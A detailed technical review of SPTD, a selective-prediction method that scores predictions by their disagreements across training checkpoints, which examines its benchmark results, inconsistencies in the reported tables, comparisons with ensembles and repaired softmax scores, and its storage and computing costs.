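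The full results include 36 comparisons, at nine coverage levels below 100% on each of the four datasets. SPTD was more accurate than softmax response in all 36. It beat self-adaptive training in 30 and tied in three. Against the ensemble, it won 13, lost 15 and tied eight. The comparisons aren't independent, since the images accepted at 50% coverage are also accepted at 60%. Still, SPTD's lead over softmax response is consistent, while there is no clear winner between SPTD and the ensemble. On CIFAR-100 at 90% coverage, SPTD made 198 more correct predictions out of 9,000 than softmax response and 18 more than the ensemble. A different test set could easily reverse the lead of 18.

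The combination did better than the ensemble alone in 29 comparisons and worse in one. It also uses the most resources of the options, because it needs ten training runs and the checkpoints from all of them.

SPTD's advantage depends a lot on coverage. At 90% coverage, which means rejecting the worst-scoring tenth of predictions, it beat softmax response by only 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 on Stanford Cars.

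### Confident errors on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, SPTD and softmax response differ most when the system rejects many images. As coverage falls from 70% to 10%, accuracy rises from 99.2% to 100.0% with SPTD but stays between 98.5% and 98.7% with softmax response.

The 1,000 images with the highest softmax response include about 13 errors, and the top 5,000 include about 70, a tenth of all the network's errors. The error rate is about the same in both groups, so among these images higher confidence no longer means lower risk. The 5,000 images with the safest SPTD scores include about 10 errors, and the safest 2,000 include almost none. Histograms of the scores are consistent with these counts, since errors and correct predictions peak at about the same softmax response.

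With SPTD, the network could classify about 70% of the images at 99% accuracy. With softmax response, it does not reach that accuracy at any coverage level in the results.

However, softmax response did unusually badly here. At 80% coverage, Rabanser and colleagues report error rates of 1.9% for softmax response and 1.6% for SPTD. Geifman and El-Yaniv's older CIFAR-10 network was about equally accurate, but its error rate with softmax response was only 0.92% at 78.6% coverage, lower than the newer network's with SPTD. The small differences in accuracy and coverage are unlikely to explain this, so the cause is probably how the networks were trained. SPTD's lead on CIFAR-10 may be smaller on a network whose softmax response works normally.

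### The claim about the state of the art

Rabanser and colleagues write in their abstract that SPTD "beats past state-of-the-art accuracy/utility trade-offs" on typical benchmarks. SPTD does beat self-adaptive training, but not deep ensembles. When the paper ranks methods by computation and performance, SPTD and deep ensembles tie for second place, behind a combination of the two. Earlier studies of selective prediction often left ensembles out, so whether the claim is correct depends on whether ensembles count as part of the state of the art.

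A second set of results in the paper is less favourable to SPTD. It gives the area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) and the AUROC (higher is better). Rabanser's thesis has the same table with the datasets named. They are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, traffic signs and house numbers, and do not include Food101 or Stanford Cars.

| Dataset | Area, softmax response | Area, SPTD | Area, ensemble | AUROC, softmax response | AUROC, SPTD | AUROC, ensemble |
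|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.918 | 0.938 | 0.939 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.181 | 0.174 | 0.159 | 0.865 | 0.872 | 0.880 |
| Traffic signs | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.015 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| House numbers | 0.027 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.895 | 0.932 | 0.912 |

The ensemble has the smallest area on all four datasets, though its lead on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs. SPTD has the highest AUROC only on the house numbers dataset. On CIFAR-100, SPTD reduces the area about a third as much as the ensemble does and improves AUROC about half as much, whereas in the main results the two methods perform equally well on that dataset.

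Part of the ensemble's lead in area could come from its higher accuracy. The paper also reports the excess area, which corrects for most of the effect of accuracy. On this measure, the ensemble is still ahead on CIFAR-100, with 0.030 against 0.037 for SPTD. SPTD is ahead on house numbers, and the two are equal on the other datasets.

### Results that don't fit together

The areas in the second set of results are too large for the networks in the first. Averaging softmax response's error rates over the ten coverage levels in the main results gives about 0.022 on CIFAR-10 and 0.107 on CIFAR-100, but the reported areas are 0.053 and 0.181. The second set may have used different networks, but its numbers also conflict with each other. Subtracting the excess area from the area should give the area for a perfect ranking. For softmax response on CIFAR-10 this is 0.053 − 0.007 = 0.046, which would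 require a network accuracy of about 71%. Comparing the methods within each column is safer than relying on the absolute values.

There is a more serious problem with the test on a larger network. Rabanser and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100 experiment with a ResNet-50 and report the same pattern of results. But between 30% and 90% coverage, the new results are equal to the old ones plus a constant for each coverage level:

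| Coverage | ResNet-50 minus ResNet-18, for each of the five methods |
|---|---|
| 90%, 80%, 70% | +1.0 |
| 60%, 50% | +0.5 |
| 40% | +0.3 |
| 30% | +0.2 |

This holds to the last reported digit for all 35 values, and the standard deviations are also identical. Five methods on a newly trained network would almost certainly not all improve by exactly the same amount at each of these levels. Rabanser and colleagues don't comment on the match, and there may be an innocent explanation, such as an error in preparing the table. Until someone explains it, the ResNet-50 results shouldn't count as independent support.

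The ResNet-50 results also repeat an odd feature of the original results. Going from 50% to 60% coverage on CIFAR-100 adds 1,000 images, of which the ensemble gets about 330 wrong. It gets only about 210 of the next 1,000 wrong, even though it ranks them as riskier. SPTD shows the same pattern. Two different scores are unlikely to misorder images this badly at the same point, so the accuracies at 60% coverage may be wrong. Softmax response shows a similar pattern on Food101 at 80% coverage, where SPTD also has its largest lead on that dataset.

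The main finding holds despite these limitations, because SPTD beats softmax response at every coverage level on every dataset. But the limitations make small differences between SPTD and the ensemble hard to trust.

### Equal accuracy by early stopping

All methods in the main results have the same accuracy at 100% coverage because Rabanser and colleagues stopped training the better networks once their accuracy matched that of the worst one. They call this accuracy alignment.

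Their defence is that a selective predictor can look good either because the network makes few errors or because the score ranks the errors last, and a score should get credit only for the second. A method with a less accurate network can still rank errors better, and a comparison of raw selective accuracies would hide this. They add that no alignment is necessary when SPTD is compared with a single other method on the same network. In one such test, on a network that had gone through self-adaptive training without early stopping, SPTD ranked errors better than the network's softmax response.

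This is a good answer to which score ranks best, but someone deciding whether to train an ensemble also cares about its accuracy, which is usually higher than that of a single network. Suppose the ten networks together would reach 77.1% on CIFAR-100 without early stopping, two points more than in the experiment, and so make 2,290 errors. If rejecting a tenth of the images still removed 28% of those errors, as in the experiment, the ensemble's accuracy on the rest would be about 82%, compared with 80.4% for SPTD. The two-point gain is invented, but even a modest gain would be enough to put the ensemble ahead, because the two methods are otherwise about equal.

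Early stopping can also affect the ranking itself. If an ensemble has to match the accuracy of a single network, each of its members must be less accurate than that network. Geifman and colleagues also found that the confidence ranking changes during training, so the stopping time can favour one score over another.

Rabanser and colleagues also tested CCL-SC, a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues that trains a network to give images of the same class similar internal values. At 90% coverage on CIFAR-100, it reached 76.5% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for softmax response. A method designed for selective prediction should do better, so the result may be a side effect of the test setup. Early stopping might have removed the method's benefit, or the settings might not have suited it.

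An alternative is to train every method fully and report the excess area or another measure that corrects for accuracy. In his thesis, Rabanser recommends such a measure for privately trained networks, where stopping early would also change the level of privacy. Reporting each method's accuracy as well would let readers judge both benefits.

### Would a repaired softmax score do as well?

The tests of SPTD did not compare it with the improvement that takes the least compute, which is to calculate a better score from the same logits. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) tested more than 20 such scores on 84 existing ImageNet classifiers. Some very accurate classifiers had confidence scores that were surprisingly bad at separating right from wrong predictions. The most extreme case was EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose error rate never fell below 5% however many images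 it rejected. With a better score, it reached a 2% error rate at 55% coverage.

The most successful repair subtracts the average logit μ from all the logits, divides the results by their overall size, and uses the largest as the score:

$$s(x) = \frac{\max_j z_j - \mu}{\left(\sum_j |z_j - \mu|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The exponent p controls how much the largest logits dominate the denominator. A user chooses it by trying several values on labelled data. Fewer than 500 images were enough for ImageNet, and fewer than 100 for CIFAR-100.

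Suppose there are four classes and p = 4. One input has the logits 8, 6, −6 and −8, and another has 2, 0, −1 and −1. Their softmax responses are 0.88 and 0.81, so the first prediction looks more likely to be right, but their repaired scores are 0.79 and 0.97, which reverses the order. The first input has large logits, but its top two are close together relative to their size. Multiplying all the logits by the same factor would change the softmax response but not the repaired score.

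To compare classifiers of different accuracy, Cattelan and Silva put the area under the risk-coverage curve on a scale from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for a random one:

$$\text{normalized area} = \frac{\text{area} - \text{perfect area}}{\text{random area} - \text{perfect area}}$$

This resolves the conflict between the two examples from Gu and Hopkins. The first ranking, with four errors among ten predictions, gets 0.37. The second, which puts its only error third from the top, gets 1.48, which correctly marks it as worse than random.

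For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the repair reduced the normalized area from 0.44 to 0.17. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably. For one of the other 26, an older network called VGG16, the repaired score was slightly worse than softmax response. Cattelan and Silva therefore recommend keeping softmax response whenever the repair does not improve results on the labelled data.

They expected overconfidence to cause the bad rankings, but highly confident classifiers tended to rank their errors well, and the ones that needed repair tended to be underconfident. They suspect the cause is training techniques that replace definite labels with softer ones, but did not establish this.

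The study also casts doubt on Rabanser's claim, in his thesis, that temperature scaling can change the order of confidences only for a vanishingly small share of inputs. He reasons that two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures, but once the temperature has passed such a point, the two stay in the new order. In his own example, one input has logits −2, −3 and −3, and the other has 0, −0.1 and −3. Their confidences are 0.58 and 0.51 at a temperature of 1, but 0.41 and 0.43 at 3, and the order remains reversed at all higher temperatures. Many pairs can change places in this way. For EfficientNet-V2-XL, Cattelan and Silva reduced the normalized area from 0.44 to 0.20 with temperature scaling alone when they chose the temperature to minimize the area. Choosing it for good calibration, as is usual, only reduced the area to 0.35.

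Nobody seems to have tested SPTD and the repaired softmax response on the same network, so it is unclear whether the repair would close the gap between them. The main results for CIFAR-100 give a rough normalized area of 0.30 for softmax response and 0.23 for both SPTD and the ensemble, a difference of 0.07. The average improvement from the repair across the 84 ImageNet classifiers was also about 0.07, counting those without a noticeable improvement as 0. On CIFAR-10, the error rate for softmax response stopped falling as coverage decreased, a problem that the repair fixed in EfficientNet-V2-XL.

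The repair can use only the final logits, while SPTD also uses the training history. Rabanser and colleagues cite Cattelan and Silva's work in support of accuracy alignment but did not try the repaired score. Testing it would require no new training and would also show whether the two methods catch the same errors.

A single network may hold further information about its errors that its logits leave out. In another experiment in his thesis, Rabanser trained a small second network to predict a ResNet-18's errors from the values in its last hidden layer. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, these predictions improved on the ResNet-18's own confidence as training went on. On CIFAR-10 they hardly did, and he concludes that the confidence there already contains most of the available information. This is hard to reconcile with the flat 98.6% in the SPTD experiments, and is another sign that softmax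 response was unusually weak in them. However, this experiment measured the squared error of the predictions, so some of the improvement on the other two datasets may come from a better overall level of confidence rather than a better ranking of the predictions.

### How the measure changes the result

The area under the risk-coverage curve gives a lot of weight to errors at the top of the ranking. With 10,000 predictions, an error in first place adds about 14 times as much to the area as an error in the middle, because it raises the error rate at every coverage level, and raises it most where the system has accepted only a few inputs. This emphasis can be misleading, since few users would operate a system at 1% coverage.

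Rabanser and Papernot describe AUGRC, a correction that Traub and colleagues proposed in 2024, which multiplies the result at each coverage level by the coverage. For errors, this replaces the error rate among accepted inputs with the share of all inputs that the system accepts and gets wrong. An error on the top-ranked input then counts only twice as much as one on an input in the middle of the ranking.

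In the main CIFAR-10 results, SPTD's error rate, averaged over the ten coverage levels, is 37% lower than that of softmax response. The correction, which multiplies each error rate by its coverage, reduces the difference to 20%, because much of SPTD's advantage comes from coverage levels at which the system would refuse most images.

Cattelan and Silva point out another limit of any single area. If the risk-coverage curves of two methods cross, each method is better for some users, and the area doesn't show which users. The curves of SPTD and the ensemble cross. On CIFAR-10 and Food101, the ensemble is better at 70% coverage and above, while SPTD is better at 50%. On Stanford Cars, the ensemble is better at 90%, SPTD from 80% to 50%, and the ensemble again at 30% and below. For a particular application, it is more useful to fix the required accuracy and compare how many inputs each method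 can answer.

### House prices, concrete and forecasts

For the regression tests, Rabanser and colleagues trained on 80% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They compared SPTD with the spread of an ensemble's predictions and with a network that predicts a bell-shaped distribution instead of a single number. A wide distribution is meant to signal an uncertain prediction, but the width was of little use for deciding which predictions to reject. SPTD and the ensemble did about equally well, except at low coverage, where SPTD was better.

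That last result rests on very few examples for two of the three datasets. At 10% coverage, R² depends on about 11 of the roughly 109 test examples for fish toxicity and on about 21 examples for concrete. Only the housing data, with about 410 examples at the same coverage, allow a reasonably steady estimate.

The forecasting tests used DeepAR, a network that reads a time series step by step and predicts its future values. The data came from a hospital dataset and the M4 competition, which includes series recorded at several intervals, such as hourly and daily. As in the regression tests, SPTD and the ensemble performed similarly, SPTD did better at low coverage, and the network's own predicted distribution did not help.

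These tests matter because most selective-prediction methods work only for classification. They also show that SPTD performs about as well as an ensemble on quite different kinds of network, although the regression networks had at most a few hundred parameters.

### Who has tested SPTD

Almost all the published evidence comes from the people who developed the method. The 2022 and 2025 papers, the thesis, and a study of private training in which SPTD did well all have the same first author. Rabanser's later comparison on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars covers softmax response, temperature scaling, self-adaptive training and a five-member ensemble, but not SPTD.

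Independent tests would be especially useful because several choices in the original experiments could have affected the result, including early stopping, training settings that produced a weak softmax response, and the settings of the competing methods. The largest network in the SPTD experiments was the ResNet-50, whose results are in doubt, and none of the experiments used text.

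## What the score does and does not say about a single prediction

The tests on image collections measure how well SPTD ranks thousands of predictions. Someone acting on a single prediction usually wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, and the score doesn't directly give that probability. In the earlier example with ten checkpoints, input B had a score of 1.39, which can't be a probability because it is above 1. Dividing it by the maximum of 2.85 gives 0.49, but that isn't an estimate of how often such predictions are wrong.

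### From a score to an error rate

To convert scores into error rates, one can sort labelled validation predictions into groups with similar scores and count the errors in each group. The table below shows this for 5,000 invented predictions by a network with an error rate of 7%.

| Score | Predictions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,500 | 70 | 2% |
| Above 0, up to 0.5 | 800 | 64 | 8% |
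| Above 0.5, up to 1 | 350 | 70 | 20% |
| Above 1, up to 2 | 250 | 90 | 36% |
| Above 2 | 100 | 56 | 56% |

A new prediction with a score of 1.39 would have an estimated error rate of 36%. With only 250 predictions in that group, chance could easily move the estimate by six percentage points in either direction. Narrower groups would contain more similar scores, but their error rates would be even less certain.

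Rabanser notes in his thesis that the raw scores need this kind of conversion when a user wants probabilities, and he suggests isotonic regression, which fits an error rate that never falls as the score rises. If the group of 350 predictions had an error rate of 36% and the higher-scoring group of 250 had a rate of 20%, isotonic regression would merge them into one group of 600 with a rate of 29%.

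The converted rates are useful for reporting a risk but worse than the raw scores for ranking, because every prediction in a group gets the same rate. To accept 90% of the 5,000 predictions, the system has to take the two safest groups and 200 of the 350 predictions in the next one. With the raw scores, it can take the 200 lowest, but with only the converted rates, it has to choose at random. Rabanser and Papernot advise against binned scores in selective prediction for this reason. Binning leaves the set of accepted inputs unchanged only when the threshold falls between two groups, although they state this without the condition.

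The 36% error rate is an average over the group, and some predictions in the group can be much more likely to be wrong than others. Suppose 100 of the 250 predictions are for blurred photographs and 150 are for sharp ones, and the network gets 75 of the blurred photographs and 15 of the sharp ones wrong. The error rate is then 75% for blurred photographs and 10% for sharp ones, so 36% is a poor estimate for both.

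A stricter standard called multicalibration requires the stated probabilities to be right within many subgroups as well as overall. Rabanser and Papernot cite a 2025 result by Gollakota and colleagues that links this standard to predicting a model's errors. If a second model can predict the errors from the inputs better than the stated probabilities do, those probabilities must be wrong for some subgroup. In this example, a second model that detected blur could predict the errors better.

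### Settled or unsettled, right or wrong

If the system in the example rejects every score above 0.5, the 5,000 predictions fall into four groups.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Settled (score up to 0.5) | 4,166 | 134 |
| Unsettled (score above 0.5) | 484 | 216 |

Most predictions are settled and right, as one would expect for inputs that resemble many training examples.

SPTD is meant to catch the 216 unsettled errors. On CIFAR-10, rejecting the 10% of images with the highest scores caught about 395 of the network's 710 errors.

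The other 605 images rejected in that test had correct labels. The network can take a long time to learn the feature that identifies an unusual image, and in that case the last change to the image's label is a correction. In the invented table, even among predictions with scores above 2, 44% are right.

Settled errors are the most dangerous, because the system answers and the user gets no warning. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, SPTD left few errors among the most stable predictions. The half of the test images with the lowest scores contained about 1% of the network's errors on CIFAR-10, 5% on Food101, 7% on Stanford Cars and 11% on CIFAR-100, whereas a random order would have put 50% there. But the test images came from the same collections as the training images, and some causes of stable errors lead to mistakes only when the data change.

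### Why a settled label can be wrong

One such cause is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In *Prospective Prediction of OOD Degradation from Source-Side Training Dynamics*, Monin (2026) trained networks to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, and marked the corner of each training image with a coloured pixel that revealed the label. In many runs the network came to rely on the pixel and was much less accurate on images without it.

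Suppose someone adds the pixel that marks the high digits to an image of a 3. A network that has relied on the pixel for most of its training will misclassify the image at every late checkpoint, and SPTD will mark the prediction as safe. In many of Monin's runs, however, accuracy with and without the pixel rose together for a long time before diverging. Checkpoints from that period might still recognize the 3 by its shape and disagree with the final label. SPTD could then detect the error if the switch to the shortcut came late enough, but Monin did not test this.

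Faulty training labels can also produce stable errors. If the people who labelled the training images called every husky a wolf, the network would learn this as easily as a correct rule. Random labelling mistakes, however, may leave traces in the history, because networks learned them late in Baldock and colleagues' experiment. Missing data can have the same effect as consistent mislabelling. A network that has no class for foxes may label a fox "dog" early in training and keep that label.

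Some classes also look alike, so networks label some birds in flight as airplanes. In other cases the image doesn't contain enough information to identify the class. If 70% of blurred photographs of a certain kind show cats and 30% show dogs, the best label for all of them is "cat". A well-trained network will settle on that label and be wrong 30% of the time.

Changing SPTD's weights cannot expose these errors. Suppose an airplane and a bird in flight both get the label "airplane" at every checkpoint. Neither has any disagreements, so for any weights

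$$g(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t \cdot 0 = 0$$

The same limit applies to every score that depends only on the record of disagreements, including the last-disagreement score, because identical records must get identical scores. Changing a score's weights can reorder only inputs whose records differ. Distinguishing the bird from the airplane requires other information, such as the softmax outputs at the checkpoints, the network's internal values or the answer of a separately trained network. Validation data might show that "airplane" predictions are riskier than others with the same score, but this would raise the estimated risk equally for the bird and the real airplane.

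### What the disagreements measure

Researchers usually distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Data (aleatoric) uncertainty remains even for a perfect model because the input does not determine the label, as with the blurred cats and dogs. Model (epistemic) uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as the network gets more training data. Chance also affects any single run, through the random starting parameters and the order of the mini-batches.

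In Rabanser's Bayesian argument, the SPTD score reflects both kinds because it estimates how much predictions vary among plausible networks. But the score measures the predictions' distance from the final label, which can differ from how much they vary. In the example with ten checkpoints, input B disagreed with its final label at three checkpoints and input E at nine. The zeros and ones that record these disagreements have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for B and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for E. B therefore varies more than E but has a lower score, 1.39 compared with 2.85.

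*Data-IQ* (2022) describes a way to compute data uncertainty from checkpoints. The method is for tabular data such as health records, where, as *Data-IQ* points out, patients with similar features can have different outcomes. It takes the probability p that each of E checkpoints gives to the correct outcome, and averages p(1 − p):

$$u_{\text{data}} = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e (1 - p_e)$$

This is one part of a larger sum. If p̄ is the average probability over the checkpoints, then

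$$\bar{p}(1 - \bar{p}) = \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e (1 - p_e) + \frac{1}{E} \sum_{e=1}^{E} (p_e - \bar{p})^2$$

The last term is the variance between checkpoints. The following table compares two invented patients. Each has two possible outcomes, and the scores use four checkpoints, with k = 2 for SPTD.

| Patient | Probability of the correct outcome | Data uncertainty | Variance between checkpoints | SPTD score |
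|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.248 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05, 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.203 | 0.81 |

Patient 1's two possible outcomes are almost equally likely, and every checkpoint assigns them nearly even odds. Since the predicted outcome never changes, SPTD gives the prediction the safest possible score. The prediction for Patient 2 is confident at every checkpoint, but the predicted outcome changes twice. SPTD therefore measures something closer to the variance between checkpoints than to the uncertainty in the data. Noise in the data raises the score only if the noise makes the predicted label change during training.

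Like dataset cartography, the *Data-IQ* method sorts examples into easy, hard and ambiguous ones, but it calls an example ambiguous when its data uncertainty, which is based on p(1 − p), is high. The examples form an arch on a plot of confidence against data uncertainty because p(1 − p) is largest when p is near 0.5. With two outcomes, p(1 − p) is the same whichever outcome is correct, so the formula could also identify ambiguous new patients. Like cartography, though, it has trouble separating easy patients from hard ones.

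The result also depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If an overconfident network assigns a probability of 0.99 to what is really a coin toss, the calculated data uncertainty is about 0.01 instead of 0.25.

### Would another training run agree?

Another way to check a prediction is to retrain the network and compare the answers. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2022) addresses decisions in medicine and lending that depend on an arbitrary choice, such as the network's random initialization. In a selective ensemble, several separately trained networks vote on each input. The ensemble returns the most popular label only if a statistical test shows that its lead over the runner-up is unlikely to be due to chance.

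The test calculates the probability that fair coin flips would give a result at least as lopsided as the vote. With ten networks, this probability is 2.1% for a vote of 9 to 1 and 10.9% for a vote of 8 to 2. At a limit of 5%, the ensemble would answer in the first case and abstain in the second. With five networks, even a unanimous vote gives 6.25%, so the five-network ensembles in the experiments abstained on every input.

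If α is the limit, a selective ensemble has a probability of at most α of giving a label other than the one most retrained networks would choose. This guarantee concerns agreement between networks. Black and colleagues note that the most common label can still be wrong, because a training procedure may reliably lead to the same mistake.

Their results show how much agreement and accuracy can differ. The "conflicts" column gives the share of test inputs on which at least two of 24 single networks with different random starts disagreed. The last two columns are calculated from the reported accuracy and abstention rates.

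| Dataset | Conflicts between single networks | Abstentions with 20 networks | Error rate of a single network | Error rate on inputs the ensemble answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 16.5% | 27.0% | 20.5% |
| Adult (income) | 8.7% | 2.4% | 15.8% | 15.0% |
| Warfarin (a blood thinner) | 9.8% | 3.1% | 31.4% | 30.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 6.1% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 6.4% |

Selective ensembles of ten or more networks never gave conflicting labels in these tests, but on the warfarin data they removed almost none of the errors. An ensemble of 20 networks that abstained on close votes still got nearly a third of the remaining inputs wrong. Most errors on this dataset are therefore stable across training runs. A low SPTD score would be even weaker evidence than ensemble agreement that a prediction is correct, because it comes from only one run.

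Networks can also make many conflicting predictions when their training data differs very little. When the only change was removing one training example, at least two of the 24 networks disagreed on 3% to 6% of test inputs for most datasets, and on 26% for German Credit, which has only 800 examples.

A single run's checkpoints cannot reveal all of this variation. Take a photograph that could be a cat or a dog, and let q be the share of a run's late checkpoints that label it "dog". Averaged over many training runs, the variance of the label splits into two parts:

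$$\bar{q}(1 - \bar{q}) = \text{average of } q(1 - q) + \text{variance of } q$$

The first part is the variation within runs, and the second is the variation between them. One run has only one value of q, so we can use it to estimate the first part but not the second, however many checkpoints it saves.

Suppose 60% of runs settle on "dog" early and the other 40% settle on "cat". Then q is always 1 or 0, the variation within runs is zero, and the variation between runs is 0.24. SPTD would score the prediction as completely stable in every run, although two runs would give different labels 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). Conversely, a label may switch back and forth in every run and still end up as "dog" each time. SPTD would then reject a prediction that retraining would reproduce.

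Rabanser describes the same limit in terms of basins, which are regions of parameter space with low loss. Late checkpoints come from one basin, while the members of a deep ensemble come from several. But SPTD ranked errors about as well as a deep ensemble in most of the image tests, so the missing variation between runs may matter less for catching errors than for predicting whether a retrained network would give the same answer.

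### Errors that no ranking could avoid

When a system answers and gets some inputs wrong, a better ranking might have helped, or the errors might have been unavoidable. Rabanser and Papernot start from the selective-classification gap, the difference between a perfect ranking and the actual one. If the network's overall accuracy is a, a perfect ranking at coverage c has an accuracy of

$$\text{best}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le a \\ a/c & \text{if } c > a \end{cases}$$

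The gap is best(c) minus the actual selective accuracy. Averaging it over all coverage levels gives the excess area used in the earlier comparisons.

A perfect ranking is impossible when the inputs don't determine the labels. Suppose a network classifies 100 photographs. It will always be right on the 40 clear ones. On each of the 60 ambiguous ones, it has an 80% chance of being right, and nothing in the photographs shows which predictions will be wrong. Its expected accuracy is 88%.

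At 70% coverage, the formula allows an accuracy of 100%. The best achievable ranking accepts all 40 clear photographs and 30 ambiguous ones, with an expected accuracy of (40 + 24)/70 = 91.4%. If the actual score accepts 30 clear photographs and 40 ambiguous ones, the accuracy is (30 + 32)/70 = 88.6%. This is 11.4 percentage points below the formula's 100%, but a better score could recover only 2.9 of them. The other 8.6 come from the ambiguity of the photographs (the figures don't sum exactly because of rounding).

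Rabanser and Papernot break the gap down further. They prove an upper bound with five terms:

$$\hat{\Delta}(c) \le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}} + \varepsilon_{\text{rank}} + \varepsilon_{\text{stat}} + \varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

In order, the terms cover:

- noise in the data
- the limits of the type of model
- poor ranking
- chance variation in a finite test set
- practical problems, such as imperfect training or a change in the data

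The ranking term is the 2.9 points from the example, the difference between the best achievable ranking and the actual one.

The terms add up to an upper bound on the gap, so they shouldn't be read as shares of it. In the example, the noise term is the average ambiguity of the accepted photographs, 40 × 0.2/70, or 11.4 points. Adding the ranking term gives 14.3 points, which is more than the whole gap.

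The formula for the model's limits also seems to contain a mistake. With labels 0 and 1, it compares the probability that the prediction is right with the probability that the label is 1. If the label is 0 with 99% probability and the network correctly predicts 0, these probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, so the formula heavily penalizes the best possible prediction. The second probability should be the probability that the best possible classifier is right. The distinction between noise, model limits and ranking is still useful, even though the numbers this formula would produce are not.

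The experiments support the general idea. On CIFAR-100 and Stanford Cars, larger networks came closer to the perfect ranking. To study noise, Rabanser and Papernot used extra human labels to select the 10%, 25% and 50% of CIFAR images on which people disagreed most. Selective accuracy was lower on the noisier images. But the paper acknowledges that the causes overlap, because a larger network can improve both its predictions and their ranking. Images that people disagree on may also be ones that the network ranks badly.

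Stable errors also differ in this way. A person can see that a bird in flight is a bird, so the image contains enough information to reveal the network's mistake, and a better score could detect it. The blurred photographs of cats and dogs don't contain enough information to tell which animal is shown. A system could still use a score to reject all of them, but it would lose seven correct answers for every three errors it avoided.

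### Unfamiliar and manipulated inputs

Error rates measured on a validation set apply only to inputs similar to those in the set. If a hospital buys a new scanner, predictions with a score of 0 could have an error rate of 20% instead of 2%, and the staff could not detect the change from the scores alone.

Rabanser and Papernot tested selective prediction on CIFAR-10 images with increasingly severe artificial corruptions and on a cancer-detection dataset whose test images came from a different hospital than its training images. As the test data shifted further from the training data, selective accuracy fell further below what a perfect ranking would achieve, so abstaining became less effective as errors became more common. They recommend combining selective prediction with a method that detects shifts or with a ranking that is robust to them. These tests did not include SPTD.

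Rabanser and colleagues tested SPTD on two kinds of unfamiliar input, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The first was photographs of house numbers from SVHN, which shares no classes with either training set. The second was adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to fool a network. The researchers made these with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the pixels to increase the loss while keeping the total change small. In both cases, the SPTD scores separated the unfamiliar images from the ordinary test images.

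They call this evidence preliminary and think future work must determine whether the approach is reliable, because unfamiliar and adversarial inputs come in many forms and are less clearly defined than wrong predictions. House numbers are a fairly easy test because they look very different from animals and vehicles. But a photograph of an unknown animal that closely resembles a cat might get the label "cat" at every late checkpoint.

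The adversarial test is also limited because the attack targeted only the final model. A change that makes the final model misclassify an image may not work on earlier checkpoints, and the resulting disagreements would raise the score. An attacker with access to the checkpoints could search for a change that makes all the late ones predict the same wrong label. If one were found, the altered image would get a low score. A convincing test of SPTD as a defence would have to include this attack.

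### Predicting when a network will fail

Monin used training dynamics to forecast when a network's accuracy will start to decline on changed data. In the coloured-pixel experiment, the changed data are the same digits without the pixel. Monin defined the start of the decline as the point where accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the changed data differ by more than five percentage points and remain so for most of the next 90 training steps.

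The forecast uses only measurements from training on images with the pixel. At each step, Monin recorded nine quantities, including the loss, average confidence, and the sizes of the gradient and parameters. For each quantity, a simple logistic regression used the current value and the mean, spread and trend over the last 100 steps to predict whether the decline would begin within the next 200 steps.

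The forecast was right 74% of the time on runs that Monin had not used to fit it, where guessing would be right half the time. It was right 72% and 71% of the time on two further sets of runs. The number of training steps alone predicted no better than guessing, so the forecast did not simply reflect how long training had lasted. Using the recent history also reduced false alarms. In runs without a decline, the forecast gave a false warning at about 3% of the steps, compared with at least 75% when it used only current values. Two of the three groups behind these figures contained only six and ten runs without a decline.

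The forecast's accuracy dropped sharply, to 58%, when Monin applied it without refitting to a different type of network. A version based only on confidence and entropy did better, at 65%, while one based on parameters and gradients fell to 38%, worse than guessing. The networks were very small, the pixel predicted the training label perfectly, and Monin used the images without the pixel to select suitable runs. It is still unknown whether the forecast works with less obvious shortcuts or larger networks.

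Even a reliable forecast of this kind would apply to the whole network at a given point in training. An engineer could use it to predict that error rates measured on familiar data will soon be misleading for changed data, but not to identify the images the network will get wrong.

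## Which checkpoints to keep, where to set the threshold, and private training

An engineer using SPTD has to decide which checkpoints to save during training and, afterward, how high a score to accept. In their main tests, Rabanser and colleagues used 1,600 checkpoints for each CIFAR network, 2,200 for Food101 and 800 for Stanford Cars. When they repeated the scoring with fewer, between 25 and 50 checkpoints gave good results across all coverage levels, and 10 were enough when the system had to reject at most 30% to 50% of inputs. More checkpoints brought smaller and smaller improvements, mostly at low coverage.

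Ties probably explain why low coverage needs more checkpoints. Suppose that all ten checkpoints agree on the labels of 6,000 out of 10,000 images. Those images all score 0, so the system cannot rank them, and no threshold gives a coverage between 0 and 60%. With 1,600 checkpoints, most of these images would have some disagreements from the first epochs, which the system could use to rank them.

### Storage and computing

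A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so a checkpoint takes up about 45 MB at 4 bytes per parameter. The table also counts forward passes, which are single runs of a network on a new input.

| Method | Training runs | Storage | Forward passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 1 | 45 MB | 1 |
| SPTD, 10 checkpoints | 1 | 0.45 GB | 10 |
| SPTD, 50 checkpoints | 1 | 2.2 GB | 50 |
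| SPTD, 1,600 checkpoints | 1 | 72 GB | 1,600 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 10 | 0.45 GB | 10 |
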